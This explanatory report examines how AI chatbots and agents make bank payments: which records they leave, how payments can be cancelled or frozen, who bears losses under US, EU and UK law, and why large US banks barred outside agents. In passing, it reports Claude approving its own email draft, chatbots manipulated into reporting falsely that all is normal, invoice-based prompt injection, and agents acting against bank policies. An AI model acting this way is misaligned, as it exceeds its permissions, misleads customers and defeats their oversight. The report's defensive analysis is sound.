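If a customer's chatbot pays her landlord Sam instead of another Sam, she may be too late to stop the payment even if she notices within seconds, because an instant transfer can arrive almost at once. She can still prevent further mistakes by withdrawing the chatbot's access or freezing her account. To get her money back, she may need proof of what she asked for and what the bank showed her, which an ordinary bank statement doesn't contain.

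### What a useful record holds

A full record of the mistaken payment would have six parts, shown here with invented values.

| Part of the record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's words | "send 200 to Sam" | Whether the software misunderstood her |
| The structured instruction | £200.00 from her spending account to Sam Reyes, account ending 5678 | What the bank was about to execute |
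| What the screen displayed | "Send 200 to Sam?" | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |
| The approval | Approve pressed at 14:02, no fingerprint | Whether somebody agreed, and how |
| The result | Paid at 14:02, with the bank's transaction number | Whether the money left, and only once |
| Who started it | The customer, through the bank's own assistant | Whether a person or software began the payment |

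The screen matters most here, because pressing a button under "Send 200 to Sam?" is weak evidence that she agreed to pay the landlord.

The last row should also show whether she approved the payment or the software made it without asking. Michael and Roesner found a label of this kind on the email draft that Claude had approved for itself, a technical field marking the draft as needing no approval. But the field was in the browser's console, a developers' tool that most people never open. A bank should put this information where its customers will see it.

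When an outside assistant makes the payment, two companies may each hold part of the record. The Council of the European Union's compromise text for the new payments regulation requires a payment initiation service to identify itself to the bank each time it starts a payment. The bank can therefore record which company sent the instruction, but not whether the customer was present. The text also forbids the bank from verifying the consent the customer gave that company, and treats such checks as an obstacle to competing services. As a result, the only record of what the customer said and saw on screen may be in the outside company's files.

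### Balance queries

Reading an account doesn't change the balance, so it doesn't appear on a statement. If somebody picks up the customer's unlocked phone and asks the chatbot about her salary, she may never find out. A useful log would record the time, the account, the kind of data and who asked. It should leave out the answer, since recording it would create another copy of the private information.

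Under the EU text, banks must provide a dashboard that lists the outside companies with continuing access to a customer's account. For each company, the dashboard shows the account, the purpose, the kinds of data, how long the consent lasts and the dates of access. The dates are useful because a company may read the account when the customer isn't asking for anything, as long as it has told her beforehand. If she last used a budgeting assistant in March and the dashboard shows that it read her account throughout May, she can decide whether she still wants it connected.

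But the dashboard doesn't have to show what the assistant was trying to find out, and the bank displays only the details that the outside company supplies. The rule covers outside services, so a bank apparently wouldn't have to list queries made through its own chatbot.

### A bank's log, a shared ledger and a signed receipt

How much a record helps the customer depends on who can read it, change it and check it.

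| Record | Who can read it | Who can alter it | How the customer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's log | The bank, and the customer if the bank shows it to her | The bank, unless its own controls prevent this | By comparing it with a copy she kept |
| Shared ledger | The organisations that run it | No single organisation, if the others keep independent copies | Only if she has direct access or somebody she trusts checks it for her |
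| Signed receipt | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, without making the signature fail | With the signer's public key |

Recording a chatbot's transactions on a shared ledger instead of a bank's private log may do little to make them visible to the customer. Bhuiyan and colleagues judged that BONIK's blockchain met the requirement for records a user can inspect, because every authorised entity can verify any transaction. The computers of the bank and the blockchain authority had full access to the data. The customer had only the chatbot, and the published data format has just four types of request: registration, login, balance query and transfer. None of these retrieves past payments, so after a mistaken transfer a customer could see that her balance had fallen by 200 but not where the money had gone.

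Balance queries were probably even harder to trace. The software could answer them by reading the ledger locally, and Bhuiyan and colleagues do not describe any entry that recorded these queries.

They recognised that opening the ledger to more organisations could harm privacy. If a second bank joined, it could read the first bank's data, so they suggested giving the banks separate blockchains. This would protect customers' privacy, but fewer organisations could then check each record, and that checking was much of the reason for sharing the ledger.

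If the bank signs a receipt and sends the customer a copy, she has her own evidence, which an ombudsman can later check. AP2's receipts for purchases use signatures in a similar way. A bank could still sign a false receipt, but it couldn't easily contradict that receipt later. The receipt also has to identify the payee's account. The customer should keep it somewhere the chatbot cannot delete it, which rules out an inbox the chatbot is allowed to manage.

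### What remains after a Ryt AI session

Chua and colleagues report that Ryt AI's fixed sequence of stages provides "a verifiable audit trail". They also report that the system never stores sensitive user data permanently, and that it discards the customer's prompts, the model's inferences, the extracted fields and the decisions when a session ends. If so, it is hard to see how an audit trail would remain when a customer disputes a payment a week later.

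Suppose she finds that RM500 has gone to Jane and insists that she asked to send RM50. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | She typed | The summary showed | The bank paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| She made a typing error | RM500 | RM500 | RM500 |
| The software misread her, and she missed it | RM50 | RM500 | RM500 |
| The summary didn't match the payment | RM50 | RM50 | RM500 |

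The bank's payment record would be the same in all three cases. In the third, she never agreed to pay RM500, but with the chat and the extracted fields gone, she would struggle to prove it.

The bank's ordinary systems presumably have a record of the payment. Because RM500 is above the threshold for a second factor, they may also have a record that she confirmed it with her fingerprint or password. But that wouldn't help determine which explanation is correct, since she could have done so in any of them.

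Chua and colleagues also calculated a hallucination rate from "production logs", so some information about the conversations must have been available for review. They don't explain what the logs contain, how long the bank keeps them or whether a customer can ask for her own. Perhaps "audit trail" only means engineers can follow a request through the stages during a session, while the bank keeps a separate payment record. That would reconcile the two statements, but it wouldn't settle the argument about RM50.

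Deleting chats protects private information from hackers, since a customer may mention a debt or an illness, or upload a bill with someone else's details on it. To be able to explain a payment, the bank could keep the messages that led to it, the summary and the customer's approval, and delete the rest. The EU text generally gives customers up to 18 months after a payment to report that it was unauthorised or incorrect, so a bank there would want to keep these records at least that long. Ryt Bank is in Malaysia and isn't subject to this rule, but its customers can also discover mistakes after a session has ended.

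A bank could store even less by giving the customer the full record and keeping only a hash:

stored hash = H(record, random number)

In a dispute, the customer would produce the record and the random number, and the bank would check that they gave the same hash as the one stored. Without the random number, a thief with the stored hashes might guess common names and amounts until one matched. However, the customer could lose her copy of the record, or hide it if it showed that she had typed RM500. A bank that has to prove she authorised the payment will probably want its own copy.

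### Instant notices

The customer should get a notice as soon as money leaves her account. Fixed code should write the notice from the executed payment and send it outside the chat, because a manipulated chatbot can report that everything went normally. The notice should state the payee's full name, the amount, both accounts and which assistant made the request. A notice for every balance query would soon become tiresome, so a regular list of these queries is probably enough, with an immediate notice when a new company first reads the account.

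The EU text requires immediate notices for some changes that could enable theft, including a request to raise a spending limit and the activation of a banking app. If the customer makes either change remotely, it normally takes effect after four hours. She can shorten or switch off the delay, but only after the existing delay has run. The Portugal Brief explains that the delay prevents a fraudster who talks her into raising a limit from emptying the account at once. It also gives her time to act on the notice. If she reports that she didn't activate the app, the bank must block the app from accessing her account or making payments.

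### Disconnecting an assistant

The EU dashboard also lets a customer withdraw an outside company's access at any time, free of charge. The company must then stop using her data. She can restore the connection within 48 hours. After that, the company must delete the data unless she chooses to let it keep them. The dashboard shows ended consents for two years, which would help her prove that an assistant read her account after she disconnected it.

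If a customer withdraws consent for a series of payments, any later payment in the series counts as unauthorised. A customer who moves house could therefore end an outside assistant's permission to pay her electricity bills. The dashboard covers companies with permission for multiple or recurring payments, so an assistant that made a single payment with her approval might not appear on it.

When a customer withdraws a chatbot's permission to make payments, the change needs to take effect at the bank. In Michael and Roesner's test of Claude Cowork, where withdrawal depended on the assistant, new sessions didn't inherit old permissions to use folders, but reopening an earlier session restored them. The only permanent ways they found to remove access were changing operating system settings, where available, and uninstalling the app. If a banking chatbot says it has cancelled the electricity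 payments, the customer should still check that the bank no longer lists the permission.

### Freezing the account

In November 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, published draft rules for a "stop switch". According to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026), a customer who uses it could no longer make payments, create new mandates or standing instructions, or register her account with another company's payment app. The account could still receive money. The RBI is taking comments until 14 December, and the rules are due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026).

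The switch would leave existing recurring payments and standing instructions running. This is sensible for rent or insurance, since a customer who panics about a suspicious message shouldn't lose her insurance cover. But the switch might then fail to stop a chatbot that is misusing a standing permission. The customer would have to withdraw that permission separately, or the bank would need a second switch that pauses every assistant. Blocking debits also doesn't prevent an assistant from reading her balance.

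The draft also includes narrower controls. A customer could turn off one payment channel, choose hours when it stays off, or limit how much goes to each payee. Someone who pays people by chat only during the day could turn off chat payments at night.

The chatbot could safely turn payments off when the customer asks, because a mistake would usually cause only inconvenience. Turning them back on should require her approval on a trusted display. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the chatbot could turn payments back on.

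### Cancelling or delaying a payment

The time a customer has to cancel depends on how she pays. Under the EU text, the usual deadlines are these:

| Payment | Last chance to cancel without anyone else's agreement |
|---|---|
| Transfer for immediate execution | Before her bank receives the order |
| Transfer scheduled for a later day | End of the business day before |
| Payment through a payment initiation service | Before she gives the service permission to start it |
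| Direct debit | End of the business day before the debit |

In a bank's own chat, pressing Approve may send the order at once, leaving a customer who types "wait, wrong Sam" five seconds later with no right to cancel. A bank can offer more than the law requires, for example by holding chat payments for a minute and showing an Undo button beside the payee's name.

In April 2026 the RBI proposed a much longer pause, a one-hour delay for digital payments above 10,000 rupees (News On AIR, 2026). The bank would provisionally debit the customer's account, and she could cancel for any reason during the hour. Outlook Money reported an exception for trusted payees she had verified in advance. This would spare people from waiting every time they paid a relative or a regular supplier, but it could also cover payments to the landlord.

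The November draft dropped the one-hour delay. It includes a voluntary scheme in which someone the customer trusts must approve, within one hour, any transfer above a limit she sets. A sensible relative might recognise a scam that she has fallen for, but would also learn about her larger payments and probably couldn't tell which Sam she meant to pay.

Banks can also stop payments themselves. The EU text requires a bank to suspend a transfer when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, though a payment being unusual isn't enough by itself. Normally the bank must then contact the customer. With an instant transfer, the bank may have to decide without hearing from her, and if it refuses the payment, it has 10 seconds to tell her.

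### After an instant payment has settled

Once the landlord has the money, it is too late to cancel or delay the payment. A notice can still alert the customer, and disconnecting the assistant or freezing the account can protect her remaining money, but none of these returns the 200. To get it back, she needs a refund or a recall, in which her bank asks for the money to be returned.

Under the EU text, a customer who has missed the deadline for cancelling a payment can revoke it only if the banks involved agree. If she used a payment initiation service, the payee must also agree. A landlord who expects to keep her as a tenant may well return the money or take it off next month's rent, but a fraudster won't agree and may already have moved the money. The payee's bank must send a payment back if the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible", but this helps only if the bank acts before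 making the money available to the fraudster.

Fraud statistics give only a rough idea of how much money people fail to get back. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that payments identified as fraudulent in Ireland came to €179.04 million in 2025, and recorded losses to €112.7 million. Customers bore €84 million of those losses, or about three-quarters. The gap between the first two totals may include some recalled money, but it isn't a recall rate. The figures also don't cover payments a chatbot makes by mistake.

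Whether a customer can get her money back can depend more on the payment method than on how quickly she reacts. If the electricity company collects her bill by direct debit, the EU text normally lets her claim the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason. She doesn't have that right if her chatbot pays the same bill by bank transfer, though she may still be entitled to a refund if she never authorised the transfer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) confirms that, under current law, a bank can't delay that refund by alleging that she was grossly negligent.

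## Who bears the loss, and why have large US banks shut out outside assistants?

If a chatbot sends 200 to the wrong Sam and he won't give it back, either the customer or a company bears the loss. Which one depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. In the United States, the EU and Britain, customers have strong protection against impostors. Their protection is much less certain when an outside assistant exceeds its instructions. Four large US financial firms now refuse to let such assistants move money.

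### When is a payment authorised?

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers who pay electronically, and Regulation E sets out the detailed rules. A transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody other than the customer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The customer received no benefit from it.

The third condition can have odd results. If the landlord takes the mistaken 200 off next month's rent, the customer has arguably benefited.

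Regulation E also has an exception that matters a great deal for chatbots. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card, password or other means of access to the person who made it. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable for those transfers until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. *AI in banking*, by the banking software company Backbase, describes a man who gives a friend his cards to buy him a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank doesn't have to refund the man.

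The exception doesn't apply if a fraudster tricks the customer into revealing her password. The commentary treats the resulting transfer as unauthorised, just as if he had robbed her. Regulation E generally doesn't cover bank wires or business accounts.

Under the EU's PSD2, by contrast, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. Britain's Payment Services Regulations use the same test, and the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation keeps it. A European customer can therefore argue that she agreed to pay 200, not 2,000, while an American customer may first have to answer questions about who made the transfer and how they got access.

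All three regimes put the burden of proof on the bank. In the United States, the bank must show that the transfer was authorised. In the EU and Britain, it must show that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that somebody used the customer's login or device isn't necessarily enough to prove that she agreed to the payment.

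### Four disputed payments

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in December 2026. The EU column gives current law, except where it mentions the new regulation, which the European Parliament has not yet passed.

| Case | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's chatbot misreads 200 as 2,000 | The bank, but unsettled if the customer approved 2,000 | The bank, but probably the customer if she approved 2,000 | As in the EU |
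| An impostor uses the chatbot | The bank, apart from $50 or $500 if the customer reports it in time | The bank, apart from up to €50 | The bank, apart from up to £35 |
| An outside assistant exceeds its instructions | Probably the customer, but unsettled for software | The bank or a licensed payment service; unsettled if the assistant used her password | As in the EU |
| A deceived customer approves the payment | Usually the customer | Usually the customer; the new regulation would refund victims of fake bank calls | The banks, up to £85,000 |

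#### The chatbot misreads the amount

If the bank's own chatbot changes a transfer from 200 to 2,000 and never shows the customer the amount, she has a strong claim everywhere. Regulation E treats an incorrect transfer as an error that the bank must investigate and correct. She normally has 60 days to complain, counted from the statement that shows the error. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or usually 45 days if it provisionally puts the money back. Citi (2026) accepts liability in its user agreement for a customer's losses if it doesn't complete a transfer "in the correct amount according to our agreement with you".

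The case is harder if the summary showed 2,000 and she pressed Approve. The bank will argue that the approved summary was her instruction, and Citi's agreement excludes responsibility for incorrect instructions. She will argue that her instruction was the sentence she typed and that the bank's software got it wrong. In Europe the bank probably has the better argument, because pressing the button is the form of consent she agreed to use. The American rules don't clearly settle the matter, because their drafters had no reason to think about a customer who gives one amount and then approves a different one supplied by the bank's software.

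#### An impostor uses the chatbot

Suppose a thief takes the customer's unlocked phone and tells the chatbot to send him $900. In the United States, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she still hasn't told the bank 60 days after it sends a statement showing the theft, she can also lose everything the thief takes from then on, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented those losses.

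Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the commentary, even a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps her protection. The European limits are lower, but a grossly negligent customer there can lose the whole amount. Even then, the bank must refund her before arguing that she was negligent.

Under PSD2, if a bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Banks should consider this before they let customers make small chat payments without a fingerprint.

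#### An outside assistant exceeds its instructions

Suppose a customer gives an outside assistant her password and tells it to pay up to $100 towards a bill, but it pays $400. On a plain reading of the American commentary, the assistant is like a co-worker who spends more than she authorized, so she bears the loss unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting transfers from it.

But the commentary is about people, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. If Meta runs the assistant, a court could treat Meta as the person to whom she gave access. If she runs the agent on her own computer, as Yue ran OpenClaw, there may be no such company, and the bank could say that she made the transfer herself with a tool that malfunctioned. She would probably lose in either case. No court or regulator seems to have tested the question, according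 to a Korean news report on the US banks' terms (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

Her argument is much stronger if an attacker took over the assistant, for instance through text hidden in an invoice. She gave access to the assistant but not to the attacker, and she could compare the attacker's use of the assistant to access obtained by fraud. The bank would reply that the transfer still came from software she had given access.

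The company behind the assistant might also be liable. Regulation E applies in full to a company that provides an electronic transfer service without holding the customer's account, if it issues her means of access and has no agreement with her bank about that access. The rule could cover a company whose assistant issues her a login for making payments, but it is much less clear whether it covers one whose assistant only uses her bank password.

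In Europe, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the assistant uses a licensed payment initiation service. If the service starts a payment of €400 when the customer agreed to €100, the payment is unauthorised. Her bank refunds her and can recover the money from the service if the service was responsible. The service must prove that it handled its part of the payment properly.

An assistant that logs in with her password has no such place in the rules. The bank could accuse her of gross negligence for sharing the password, or argue that she had appointed the assistant to act for her. The second argument depends on national law about agents, so the same mistake could have different results in Paris and London.

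#### A deceived customer approves the payment

When a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money herself, Regulation E usually gives her no right to a refund, because she initiated the transfer. Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center, have asked Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, to such payments.

Current EU law doesn't give her a general right to a refund either. The new regulation would require her bank to refund her if the fraudster posed as the bank and she reported the fraud to the police, told the bank promptly and was not grossly negligent. That rule would not apply if the fraudster posed as her colleague Sam.

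Britain requires much more of its banks. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for most authorised push payment scams made by domestic transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself.

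A chatbot that misses the signs of a scam, as every model in FraudBench sometimes did, can therefore cost a British bank money.

The British scheme covers consumers whom a fraudster deceives into making a payment, but it fits less well when the fraudster deceives a consumer's software. In RUSI's invoice case, the owner never heard from the fraudster and never approved the payment, so would probably have to claim that it was unauthorised. If a court decided that the general permission to settle invoices had authorised the payment, the owner might have no claim under either rule, even though an owner personally deceived by the same invoice would have received a refund.

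### The October 2026 restrictions

Within one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab, a large broker, said that outside assistants could not move customers' money. The announcements followed Meta's launch of Muse, a personal assistant, in September. PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week. That count includes only the attempts Schwab recognised, and it seems low for a broker of its size. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks detected agents that had entered accounts or tried to make transactions against the banks' policies.

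*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside assistants log in or carry out transactions, but does let customers give certain data-sharing companies limited, read-only access to their accounts. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, and will keep outside agents out of its systems until it has built its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

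JPMorgan and Bank of America thus described restrictions that they might later relax. Neither gave a date.

#### The banks' reasons

The simplest reason for a bank to block an assistant is that customers share their passwords with it. A customer who asks for help with her budget may only want the assistant to read her balance, but her password usually lets it make transfers as well. The company that runs the assistant then has to store the password, and anyone who steals it gets the same access. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) reports that the bank's advice specifically covers AI agents.

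Bank of America also wants to avoid customers being unable to trace money that an agent has moved. An assistant looking for better interest rates might send savings through two or three companies in a month. Each company would see only its own transfers, and the customer might not know which one to call if some of the money went missing.

The uncertain law gives the banks another reason for caution. A bank that accepts an assistant's payment may later have to refund it without having seen what the customer asked for. The industry was already worried about this in autumn 2025, when the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, held a symposium on such payments. The resulting paper, *Agentic AI Payments*, has a chapter on what existing law covers and where it has gaps.

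Finally, Bank of America believes that a person should approve money leaving an account. Many customers may agree, since PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase.

These are good reasons to stop assistants from logging in with customers' passwords, but weaker reasons to refuse every payment an assistant proposes. An assistant could send a proposed payment to the bank through an approved connection, and the bank could show the details on its own trusted display for the customer to approve. The customer would not have to give the assistant a password, and the bank would know which company had proposed the payment. Banks need time to build such a connection, so a temporary ban is reasonable, though a permanent one would be harder to justify on safety grounds.

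#### What the banks stand to lose

Banks also profit from money that customers leave idle. Albu describes a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, on what would happen if assistants moved that money automatically. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while assistants could find accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking would earn $10 a year at the average rate and at least $330 if an assistant moved the money to one of those accounts.

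JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual earnings. That figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because people and businesses need some of this money for next week's bills and many customers would never ask an assistant to move it. But even a fraction of $47 billion would give the banks a strong reason to block outside assistants.

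The banks themselves have told regulators about this risk. It affects more than their shareholders, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans. Still, customers have a right to choose a better account even when their choice doesn't suit the bank.

According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan is also developing a service called Smart Cash that moves idle money, and Schwab is introducing its own assistant, Charley. Both firms can offer automation that their customers may not get from a competitor, so they gain from keeping outside assistants out while also deciding when those assistants are safe enough. Their security concerns may still be sincere, since a firm can test and control its own software in ways it can't test and control Meta's.

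The restrictions still allow one form of competition. An assistant with permission to read an account can tell the customer that she is losing $320 a year, and she can move the money herself. How well the ban protects the banks' deposits will therefore depend partly on how many customers do this.

### Does a customer have a right to use an assistant?

People already delegate their banking to spouses, accountants and, under a power of attorney, adult children. US law gives some support to customers who want an assistant to do the same job, but mostly for reading accounts.

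Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to give consumers their account data on request. The Act defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have let customers send their data to outside companies free of charge. Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the bureau decided to rewrite it. That October, a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during the rewrite.

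The CFPB reopened the questions of who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for customer data. JPMorganChase has already reached a deal to charge Plaid for that data. In American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*, Martin Kleinbard, a former senior fellow at the CFPB, said the deal showed the need for a new rule to clarify everyone's responsibilities. If Plaid passes the cost on, an assistant that reads accounts through it could become more expensive, even though the customer has a legal right to her data.

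Even a new rule might not help with payments. The 2024 rule covered the account details a company needs to start a payment, but it did not require a bank to carry out an order an assistant gave through the bank's own app. The four firms can therefore let approved connections read accounts while refusing transfers.

Customers in the EU and Britain have a firmer right to use outside services. If they can reach their account online, they may use a licensed payment initiation service, and the bank can deny it access only for justified reasons such as suspected fraud. The use of AI to choose payments wouldn't by itself entitle a European bank to block all such services. The bank could still refuse an unlicensed assistant that logged in with the customer's password. European law thus gives developers an incentive to get a licence, while the American rules do not.

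### Who can prove what the customer delegated?

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on this problem at its annual conference in November 2026. Say a customer asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes for up to $80, and it spends $140. The bank can see that $140 went to a shoe shop, but not whether the customer set a limit of $80, set no limit, or set one of $140 and then regretted it.

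The panel also noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, as PYMNTS reports. US law lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. Regulation E gives debit card customers no equivalent right, although the card networks' rules may help them. Neither kind of dispute fits the shoes very well, because the customer's complaint is with the agent, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered at the price it accepted.

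An enforcement attorney from New York told the panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes sense because the provider can test the software, fix it and spread the cost of mistakes over all its users, while a customer can do little except watch it closely, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Liability would also give providers a reason to keep good records of what customers ask for.

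The proposal doesn't solve the problem of proof. If the provider holds the only copy of the conversation, it controls the evidence in a dispute about its own mistake. If the customer's word is enough, she can regret buying the shoes and falsely claim that she had set a limit. A signed mandate with an $80 maximum would settle most such cases if the bank received a copy. If the mandate said only "find me some decent running shoes," the provider and the customer would still argue about what she meant.

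### Banks write the loss into their terms

The banks acted before the law developed. In November 2026 Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its user agreement. If a customer gives such an agent her login details or lets it use her account, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it misunderstood her, did something she never intended or exceeded her instructions. She is responsible for monitoring the agent, and Citi has no duty to investigate whether the agent's actions conflicted with her instructions.

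If someone else obtains the login details she gave the agent, even by theft, then under the terms Citi will treat that person's actions as authorised too.

송 reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning the same week. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms from 24 November, with a clause on outside AI tools. According to 송, these terms treat an AI agent as the customer's representative and its transactions as authorised, even those the customer didn't want. Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) adds that the banks say they won't reverse an automated assistant's transactions, even mistaken ones.

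A bank can't make a payment authorised just by calling it authorised in a contract. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so each part of Citi's section is enforceable only as far as the law supports it.

The part about an agent that exceeds its instructions has some support, because it resembles the commentary on family members and co-workers. Citi also qualifies it with "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The part about leaked passwords looks much weaker. The customer didn't give the hacker access, and carelessness with a password doesn't reduce her protection under Regulation E. Citi's qualification appears only in the sentence about the agent's errors, but the Act protects her even without it.

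Another clause makes Citi's records conclusive about any use of a customer's login details unless substantial evidence contradicts them. A consumer who disputes a transfer can answer that the Act puts the burden of proof on the bank.

These terms could still deter people with good claims. A customer who reads that she is responsible for whatever a hacker does may never ask for the refund the law gives her. Small businesses are in a worse position because the Act doesn't protect them. Citi's agreement covers them as well as consumers, and if a business lets an agent pay its invoices, who bears the loss may depend largely on the contract.

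Citi exempts the AI tools it provides. This is defensible, since Citi controls those tools and can see what the customer asked them to do. But two customers whose assistants make the same mistake could be treated differently because one assistant belongs to Citi. The exemption also doesn't guarantee a refund. If a Citi assistant misread an amount and the customer then approved it, she would still have to argue about whether her original request or her approval counted as her instruction.

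Regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, and some officials thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying. Regulators seem less comfortable with the terms that followed. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to their customers.
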